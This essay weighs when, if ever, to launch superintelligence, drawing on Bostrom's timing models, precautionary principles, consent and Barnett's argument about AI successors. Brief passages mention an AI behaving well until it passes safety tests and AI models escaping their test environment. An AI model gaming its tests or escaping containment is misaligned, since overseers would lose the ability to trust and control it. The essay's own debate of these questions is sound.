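The limit depends heavily on how long people would live after launch. If superintelligence did not affect ageing and people had 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still higher than the 10% to 25% that most of the worried insiders gave in September 2026.

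The general condition for launching is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before launch and q₁ afterwards. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying lives another 1/m years on average, so q₀/m₀ is the expected value of a person's remaining life without superintelligence, and q₁/m₁ is its expected value after a successful launch. If each year after launch were twice as good as a year before it, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% for a life expectancy of 1,400 years after launch, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for one of 60 years.

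Many readers took 97% to be a risk that Bostrom considers acceptable. One critic, commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cited a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which the critic thought almost everyone would find horrible. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse still, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

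Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting technology advance. He is right that a rise in life expectancy doesn't make a policy acceptable, but his own table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which encourages the misunderstanding.

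### How long to wait

In practice people could also launch later. A delay gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant proportion every year. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive when it happens, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The symbol r is the rate at which the risk falls, so a 10% yearly fall means r is about 0.105.

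Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best moment to launch, which comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If researchers are making no progress, r is zero and this threshold is 97.1%, as before. The faster they make the system safer, the lower the threshold, because each year of waiting reduces the risk more. The delays below are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formula.

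| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little when progress in reducing risk is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The longest delays come from a very high starting risk combined with slow but real progress. For example, a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year justifies waiting 58 years. If a 99% risk never falls, it is best never to launch.

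These delays are less precise than they look, because launching a few years late often lowers life expectancy only slightly. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Launching immediately gives people an average of 1,120 more years, launching at the best moment, eight months later, gives them 1,121, and waiting five years gives them 1,094. Compared with the eight-month delay, the five-year delay reduces life expectancy by about 2% and lowers the chance that everyone dies from about 19% to about 12%. Even a small concern for anything besides their own lifespan would lead a person to prefer the longer delay.

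### Discounting and the value of a longer life

In the model so far, a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years at 3% a year. The 1,400 years after launch are then worth about as much as 33 years today, and the 40 years without launch are worth about 18. The limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%, so the higher figure depends on valuing years many centuries away as much as the next one.

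Bostrom makes two further adjustments. If life after launch is twice as good, the limit goes back up to about 72%. But extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would toss a coin for the chance to double their remaining life if tails meant immediate death. Using a degree of caution taken from health economics research, Bostrom puts the limit at about 61%.

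The next table gives his delays when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the adjustments in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
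| Extra years worth less as life gets longer | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom concludes that these adjustments leave the results much the same. That holds when the risk falls by 10% a year, but slower progress can change the recommendation. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the basic model favours launching immediately, while adding discounting alone makes it favour a delay of 29 years.

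Even in the last row of the table, which includes every adjustment, a risk that starts at 20% or more is still about 18% to 22% at the best time to launch. Someone who follows the model would wait more than a decade in some cases and then take roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic formula, with risk falling by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live would launch immediately even at a starting risk of 50%, while someone with 60 years left would wait about four years at a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

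Prioritarians think that helping people counts for more when they are badly off. Giving extra weight to the old and the sick for this reason makes the best delay shorter. Bostrom also considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the young have far more to lose from a failed launch than the old, and the best delay becomes significantly longer.

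He rejects it because he thinks people mistake the illnesses of old age for old age itself, and superintelligence would remove the illnesses. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health, so they evidently still valued their time.

Another commenter questioned the assumption that everyone would get the life-extending treatment. If only billionaires could get it, the average gain would be tiny. Bostrom says that questions about which countries and people would benefit most are outside his scope. This leaves the argument from priority for the worse off incomplete, since poor people gain from an early launch only if they can get the treatment.

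### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom next drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, researchers can study only weaker ones. Between building the system and deploying it widely, its makers can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. He therefore expects rapid progress at the start of this period and slower progress later. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and then 2%.

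Time is much more valuable once the system exists and can be studied. The first 1.3 years of this schedule would cut the risk almost in half, while five years of progress at 5% a year before the system exists would cut it by less than a quarter.

Suppose the system is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the risk is 20% today. The best pause after the system arrives lasts about nine months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and if it starts at 95%, five years. Bostrom sums up the best approach when people can also choose how fast to build the system as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Those who put the risk at 20% would do best to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, so they would launch 1.3 years from now instead of nearly six.

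In these models, a system that has been built poses no risk of extinction until someone launches it. Many researchers fear that a dangerous AI would escape earlier, while people were still studying it. OpenAI models got out of their test environment in July 2026, though they were far from superintelligent. If building the system is dangerous, hurrying to build it could be the worst mistake. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once such systems exist, for example through new bioweapons or war. In his model, that danger is a reason for a shorter pause, because more people would die during the wait.

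He also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule that depends on safety tests, much like a conditional pause. In this version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is better than any fixed date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

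Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. He also assumes that an AI cannot cheat the tests, which rules out one of the main reasons people give for a halt, that a dangerous AI might behave well until it has passed.

None of these delays accounts for the ways a pause could go wrong, and Bostrom lists 14 of them. A pause might come too early and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. It might produce box-ticking that doesn't reduce the risk, or cause a recession. The work might move to less careful countries, to secret projects or to the military, and accusations of cheating might lead to conflict. Enforcement might require a totalitarian state. A brief pause might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended. While the pause lasted,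 the world would also lack help from advanced AI against other threats.

Campaigning for a pause could also do harm. It might intensify competition between countries, push some campaigners into violence, or lead AI companies to close ranks against safety researchers. If nobody listened and no catastrophe followed, people might ignore later warnings. One commenter objected that many of these harms would result from a failed pause, so they aren't reasons to oppose a successful one. That is true, but any attempt at a pause may fail.

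Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thought any company's lead was only a few months, which is shorter than many optimal pauses in his models.

### Living longer without superintelligence

The harm from waiting depends on how many people would die during the delay, and medicine might lower that number without superintelligence. One critic complained that Bostrom works out eight detailed scenarios for safety research but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough against ageing. The critic wrote that readers who look at Bostrom's main results are in effect assuming that this chance is close to zero.

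Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as the system is ready. If the system exists today and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. A much smaller improvement, such as ordinary medicine doubling people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, would also lengthen the best delay. In the basic formula, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay would rise from eight months to 6.6 years.

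In reply to comments, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it had been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and took this as another reason to pause late. The critic still has a point, because choosing the best date requires estimating how likely a breakthrough is as well as how it would change that date.

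Other commenters asked about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that doctors can one day revive them. Bostrom thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods preserve people well enough, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up. If he is right about the methods, people who sign up and die during a delay might later be revived, so for them the model overstates the harm of waiting.

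### The people the model leaves out

The strongest criticism, from the mathematician Olle Häggström, concerned Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Häggström had long regarded Bostrom as one of the main influences on his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to disown reckless conclusions by calling them the results of one perspective. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for which perspective he studies first, since superintelligence may arrive before he studies the others. He also objects that Bostrom does not address consent in his paper.

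Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the model misrepresents even the people it counts. Ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and a count of life-years leaves this out. On the point about children, Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who would gain from an early launch, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out. This reply covers only relatives who are already alive, so it doesn't address Häggström's concern for generations that haven't been born.

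Bostrom told his critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that governments are usually even more selfish than his model assumes, since they care little about people in other countries. One critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but thought it a big step from there to being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone alive gets to finish their life happily.

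A commenter then rebuilt the basic model on the assumption that people care a little about the future and would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect another 1,008 years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Every delay in the basic model grew by at least four years, and launching immediately was no longer optimal in any case. The commenter also found a misprint in the basic model, which gave the delay for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year as 14.3 years instead of 31.4.

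Bostrom's short delays depend on people giving almost no weight to what happens after they die, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the paper to argue for speed.

### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths during a delay matter much less than humanity's survival. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they lower existential risk. The generation that waits may die before it sees the benefits, but later generations can still enjoy them.

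Binder's 2021 model weighs the risk of building superintelligence against the risk of waiting. Until someone builds an aligned superintelligence, humanity faces a small yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Building it carries a single large risk, but success removes the others. The aim is to maximize the chance that humanity survives both. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year raises the chance of a successful launch, in relative terms, by more than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The best time to launch is when the two are equal.

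The same rule can be applied to one person's survival, with the yearly chance of ordinary death in place of the chance of extinction. An invented example, which comes from neither Bostrom nor Binder, compares the two. The risk of a failed launch starts at 20% and halves every five years, which means that r is about 0.139. If p is the current risk and h is the yearly hazard of waiting, the rule is

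r × p/(1 − p) = h, so the best moment to launch is when p = h/(h + r).

For an average person, h is 2.5%, and the best time to launch is after about two years, when the risk has fallen to about 15%. For humanity, if h is 0.1%, the launch should wait about 24 years, until the risk has fallen to about 0.7%.

| Launch date | Chance that an average person alive today survives to benefit | Chance that humanity survives |
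|---|---|---|
| Now | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| After 2 years | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| After 24 years | 54.5% | 96.9% |

Waiting 24 years would reduce the average person's chance of seeing the benefits by about a third, but it would also cut the chance of human extinction from 20% to about 3%. Two people who agree on every fact in this example could still disagree by 22 years about when to launch if only one of them counts future generations.

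The longer delay depends on the risk from other causes being low, but nobody knows what that risk is. If it were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best delay in the example would be only about eight years. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues more generally that delay tends to reduce the total danger if AI is a large part of it, and to increase it otherwise.

The example also gives a reason to worry about who decides. A ruler who cared only about their own survival would launch once the risk fell to 15%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it is below 1%. Safety research that lowered the risk from 20% to 15% could therefore make things worse, because the ruler would then launch two decades too early.

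This kind of model gives little support to a permanent ban. If a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes remains, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so at some point even a dangerous launch becomes the better gamble. But people could reasonably halt development with no fixed end date, wait for the risk from launching to fall, and resume decades later.

### Weighing extinction against economic growth

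The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in order to become richer. Houlden (2024) explains the basic set-up in *The AI Dilemma*, a summary for non-economists. Society can turn on AI for a period that it chooses in advance. While AI is on, the economy grows unusually fast, but there is a constant yearly risk of extinction. When society turns AI off, both the growth and the risk stop.

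If AI runs for T years, with a growth rate of g and a yearly extinction risk of δ, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT) and, if it survives, ends up e^(gT) times as rich. The best T depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. In one example, growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in it.

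If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, the best choice is to leave AI on for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If well-being instead has a ceiling, the best choice could be to leave AI on for as little as four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. (The second result uses a standard utility function in which well-being rises by 1 − 1/c when consumption grows by a factor of c.) People who agree completely about the danger could therefore differ widely about how much of it to accept.

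Houlden extends the model to let the economy grow without AI, which generally shortens the time that AI should stay on, because people give up less by turning it off. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, used an economic model in 2020 to suggest that faster growth could improve humanity's odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk at first. Humanity may be in a dangerous period in which it can build weapons that might destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety, and faster growth could shorten that period.

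Jones also considers the case where AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes. According to Bostrom, this greatly increases the total risk that is acceptable in the model. Earlier work by Hall and Jones suggests this is because an extra dollar matters less as people get richer, while an extra year of life keeps its value. Someone who expects AI mainly to raise incomes should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

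## Precaution, consent and future generations

Bostrom and Jones need a probability of extinction before they can draw any recommendation from their models. Many supporters of a halt think no calculation is necessary, because nobody should build a technology that might kill everyone, whatever the exact odds. If they are right, the mere possibility of extinction is enough to create a duty to stop. People most often justify this step with the precautionary principle.

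### Weak, strong and catastrophic precaution

Regulators often ignored early warnings about asbestos because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease. By the time the proof came, it was too late to prevent much of the harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, experiences like this are one of the main reasons people want a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. But they disagree about what the rule is, and in *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts at least twenty incompatible definitions.

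The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for doing nothing but leaves governments free to choose what to do. A government could comply by requiring outside tests of AI models.

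About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It says that society should take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and that those who want to carry it out must show that it is safe. An AI company would then have to show that a potentially dangerous system was safe before building it.

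The most extreme version of the precautionary principle is the catastrophe principle. It requires people to stop any activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe is and whatever they would lose by stopping. Someone who accepted it would have to support a halt to AI development even if they put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion.

The standard objection is that a ban might cause a catastrophe too. The work could move to secret laboratories, or the government that enforces the ban could become a permanent tyranny. Anyone who follows the catastrophe principle must therefore reject the ban as well as the technology, and probably every option in between. Sunstein calls the principle "paralyzing" for this reason, and thinks people find it helpful only when they ignore some of the risks.

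The philosopher Neil Manson makes the same point by comparing the catastrophe principle with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* describes his reply to the wager, which is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to avoid harm. Likewise, if a bare possibility counts, any precaution might have a terrible outcome.

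A halt to AI development would involve a lot of action. Krueger's plan to dismantle the world's advanced chip factories is certainly an activity, so under the Wingspread wording he would have to show that it is safe. This weakens a possible defense of the strong version, that the burden of proof falls only on people who want to *do* something risky and that stopping AI means not doing something.

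### The least bad worst case

Philosophers have tried to turn precaution into a more precise rule called maximin, under which you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and with option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. You have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. Under maximin, you would choose B, and most people would agree.

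The rule leads to worse choices in other cases. In an example from the encyclopedia, one option is worth either 7 or 6, and the other is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, although the second option's best outcome is far better and its worst is only slightly lower. Maximin would still select the first option if the second had a 99% chance of being worth 15.

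Gardiner therefore limits the rule, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls. He would apply maximin only when four conditions hold:

- nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are;
- the people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes they could not accept;
- the threats are realistic.

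Gardiner's conditions exclude far-fetched threats, such as a vengeful God who punishes cautious people, because a threat must be realistic. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and the number of AI researchers who take it seriously is some reason to think it realistic. The condition that people care little about potential gains is much harder to meet. Bostrom's heart patient cares a great deal about what he would gain from the operation, and anyone with a disease that superintelligence could cure might feel the same. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A healthy person who is happy with an ordinary lifespan might meet Gardiner's condition, but that person can't speak for everyone.

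Maximin has a further problem, even setting the gains aside. The cautious option must guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a halt can't do that if it might collapse into a secret race that kills everyone. The worst outcome would then be the same with or without a halt, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A supporter of the halt could reply that extinction is much less likely if governments try to stop. That may well be true, but maximin doesn't take probabilities into account, so the reply depends on comparing the probability of extinction under each policy instead.

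Another rule, minimax regret, gives more weight to benefits that people forgo. The regret of a choice is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome that was possible in the same circumstances. Under this rule, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a halt is worth 0, a safe superintelligence is worth 100, and a deadly one is worth −1,000. The largest possible regret is 1,000 for building, if the superintelligence turns out to be deadly, and 100 for halting, if it would have been safe, so people should halt. If a safe superintelligence were worth 2,000 instead, the largest regret from halting would rise to 2,000, and they should build. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but its result depends on how good people think the future could be.

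Other philosophers prefer looser versions of the precautionary principle. David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, meaning, among other things, measures that are effective, cost-effective and proportionate to the threat. This version avoids paralysis, but it doesn't favour a halt over other measures, because people who disagree about a halt disagree about whether it would be effective and proportionate. More sceptical philosophers think the precautionary principle cannot work as a decision rule. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, reports Martin Peterson's argument that precise versions of it conflict with other rules of rational choice.

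Sunstein argues in *Maximin* that the maximin rule, a form of precaution, is usually a bad one for regulators but becomes attractive when the worst cases are "very bad, and not improbable". In those cases, though, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might lead to the same choice, and officials may not need a precise estimate of the risk to use it. If they know only that the risk is between 10% and 25%, they can still adopt a policy that would be worthwhile at 10%.

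### A legal duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claim that precaution, the duty to act on uncertain threats, has become a general principle of international law, since treaties apply it to chemicals and biotechnology as well as to the environment. They connect this principle to the right to life, which states have accepted in several human rights treaties.

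The right to life forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from danger. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to protect to a waste-collection site and a reservoir near people's homes. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years in the future. States can therefore have a duty to protect people from a danger that is not yet certain or immediate. Human rights law requires governments to control dangerous activities on their territory, including ones that could kill people in other countries, but it places no direct obligations on AI companies.

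Under the case law, governments must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of a dangerous activity, with some freedom to choose the means. A licence allows an activity to go ahead under conditions, so this looks much more like a duty to reform than a duty to halt. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, and a government could presumably also fulfil the duty with a ban.

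Druzin and colleagues come closest to requiring a ban when they discuss reversing the burden of proof. Governments would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understood the harm those products might do, including any threat to human existence. No company could meet that standard for superintelligence today. But Druzin and colleagues admit that this interpretation doesn't yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. The rule could also come too late if the danger begins in the laboratory, because it would apply only when a company wanted to sell a product.

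The claim that precaution is a general principle of law is also disputable. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. The law is more useful for defending a ban that a government has already chosen. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal body ruled that a country may base health measures on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A country that outlawed superintelligence could use the same defence even if most scientists thought the danger was small.

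### Pascal's mugging

A stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion trillion people. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in a billion billion, refusing would cause a million deaths on average, so it seems you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. If you always multiply the size of a harm by its probability, a tiny chance of a vast loss can outweigh everything else you care about, and you will end up obeying whoever makes the most extravagant threat.

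Critics say that worrying about extinction from AI gives too much weight to a very unlikely disaster. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows how it could. If releasing a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, it would kill 8,000 people on average. Including the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in future, one of Bostrom's more conservative estimates, raises the average to 10 billion deaths. Häggström thinks the figure of 8,000 deserves serious weight, but he won't declare the release wrong on that calculation alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

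An estimate of 10% or more avoids this problem. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing you and your family. You can refuse without considering trillions of descendants. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to an expected 800 million deaths among people already alive. The argument against taking that risk doesn't depend on huge numbers of future people, though you might still accept the risk for a large enough benefit, as Bostrom's patient does.

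However, a decision should depend on how much it would change the risk. A treaty that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would be nothing like Pascal's mugging. Making a great sacrifice for a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving all future generations is much closer to it, even if the overall risk is high.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that people state the highest risk of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. He calls this number a person's Faust parameter, and his own is 2%. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them, so a limit like Aaronson's makes sense only for the whole course of AI development.

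### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

A 10% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is a good reason to act only if there is some reason to believe it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there is no such reason. They think forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, none of which works for extinction from AI.

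Forecasters usually estimate the probability of an event from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. They can also reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. No comparable theory covers technological progress and human politics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

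Their best evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to change each other's minds, with little success.

| Estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group gave at least | 12% | 1% |
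| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter of the group gave at most | 0.25% | Close to zero |

Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet it would take about a hundred million predictions to tell with confidence which of the two was better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

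Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits people's freedom, and that a risk estimate nobody can justify doesn't qualify.

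Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates are guesses, and it is a mistake to treat 10% as a measurement. But that doesn't mean the risk is small. One reader pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting development is unnecessary, or that it would probably make extinction more likely. The reader thought governments should look for policies that help whether the risk is high or low.

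Another reader argued that these numbers depend on how much work to make AI controllable the forecaster assumes. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no natural equivalent of that baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building a product.

Häggström agrees that the risk can't be calculated precisely, and in an online comment he declined to offer a calculation because the uncertainties are so large that it would only be decoration. He still judges the risk to be in double-digit percentages, and thinks AI companies should have to show convincingly that it is small before they release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict development. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do while the size of the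 risk is unknown, and better forecasting wouldn't settle that.

Unreliable estimates could even strengthen the case for precaution. Gardiner's version of maximin applies only when nobody can estimate the probabilities, so if Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works, one of his four conditions is met. The other three would still need separate support.

### Asking for permission

The taxi driver in Häggström's example asks his passengers before he tries to jump the bridge. Häggström objects that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. This objection doesn't depend on the exact size of the risk, just as a surgeon who operates on you without permission wrongs you even if the operation was worth the risk.

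Medical informed consent is hard to apply to a technology that affects everyone. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and Häggström accepts that this would halt technological progress. Under majority rule, the minority would bear the risk without having agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent, because people would have no right to opt out.

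Häggström therefore asks for something weaker, which he calls "democratically legitimate collective consent". He imagines elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, he asked more specifically that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

If he is right, companies should not build superintelligence yet, since nobody has asked the world's population and there is no obvious way to do so when many people live in countries without free elections. His principle supports a halt that could be lifted if people consented, much like the one in the public statement that Des Browne signed. It doesn't support a permanent ban or a halt to work on AI systems that pose no such danger.

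A halt also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could say that the majority has no right to take that chance away. Häggström could reply that exposing people to a new danger is morally different from failing to rescue them from an old one, and most people agree. But the difference is smaller when the majority uses the law to stop someone else from attempting the rescue. The need for consent is a strong reason why a few companies shouldn't make this decision alone, but it gives less guidance about what everyone else should decide.

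### Whether AI successors would matter

Counting future generations favours a longer delay. Longtermists, who think the distant future matters enormously, often argue that even a small reduction in the risk justifies a long delay, because extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold.

Matthew Barnett thinks this argument relies on an assumption its supporters rarely state. It works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind to build a civilisation. But if AI systems killed or replaced humanity, they might build a civilisation of their own, perhaps one that spread across the galaxy. Utilitarians are supposed to count everyone's well-being equally, regardless of species. If the AI systems had experiences or preferences that mattered, the future could still contain immense value. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human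 species, which isn't a utilitarian idea.

He says extinction would be a moral disaster for the people who died, but he compares their deaths with the deaths that a delay would cause. Suppose a ten-year pause cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people die each year, so about 680 million, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. If AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

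This calculation, like Bostrom's person-affecting model, depends on the starting risk. If the same pause cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it would prevent more deaths on average than it caused, even if, as Barnett assumes, AI would have saved everyone who died in the meantime. To prevent as many deaths as it causes, the pause has to lower the risk by a little more than 0.8 percentage points a year. Barnett accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thinks extinction is very likely.

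Barnett's critics replied that he was assuming far too much about AI. Nobody knows whether AI systems will be conscious, or whether their preferences will matter morally. He answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might turn out better than a human one as easily as worse. But if nobody knows whether the successors would have any value, that is a good reason to find out before they replace everybody, because a mistaken replacement would be permanent. Utilitarians therefore have a reason to delay while the question is studied, provided the delay is temporary.

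Other critics openly gave humanity special concern. One argued that people alive today share a great deal with future humans through genes and culture, and much less with an AI's goals. The same critic thought each generation inherits obligations to the next and has no right to hand over its descendants' influence to machines. Barnett compared this concern for human values to caring about North American values, and pointed out that every generation is replaced anyway. But the comparison leaves out how the replacement happens, and parents who die of old age and leave the world to their children haven't suffered the same wrong as people killed by their successors.

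Barnett has identified a gap in the longtermist argument, but most people who fear extinction don't rely on that argument. They don't want themselves or their children to die, and many also want humanity to continue for its own sake. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but now considers it an impractical detour. He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI may kill everyone alive today by 2030.

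### The value lost if nobody builds AI

Longtermism can also support the case against a ban. Some longtermists say that without advanced AI, humanity will never settle other star systems, end scarcity or protect itself from every natural disaster. Humanity might survive for another 100,000 years, living much as it does now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid destroyed it. On this view, that future would contain perhaps a billionth of the possible value, so never building AI would be almost as bad as extinction. Such a future might even count as an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which includes any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential.

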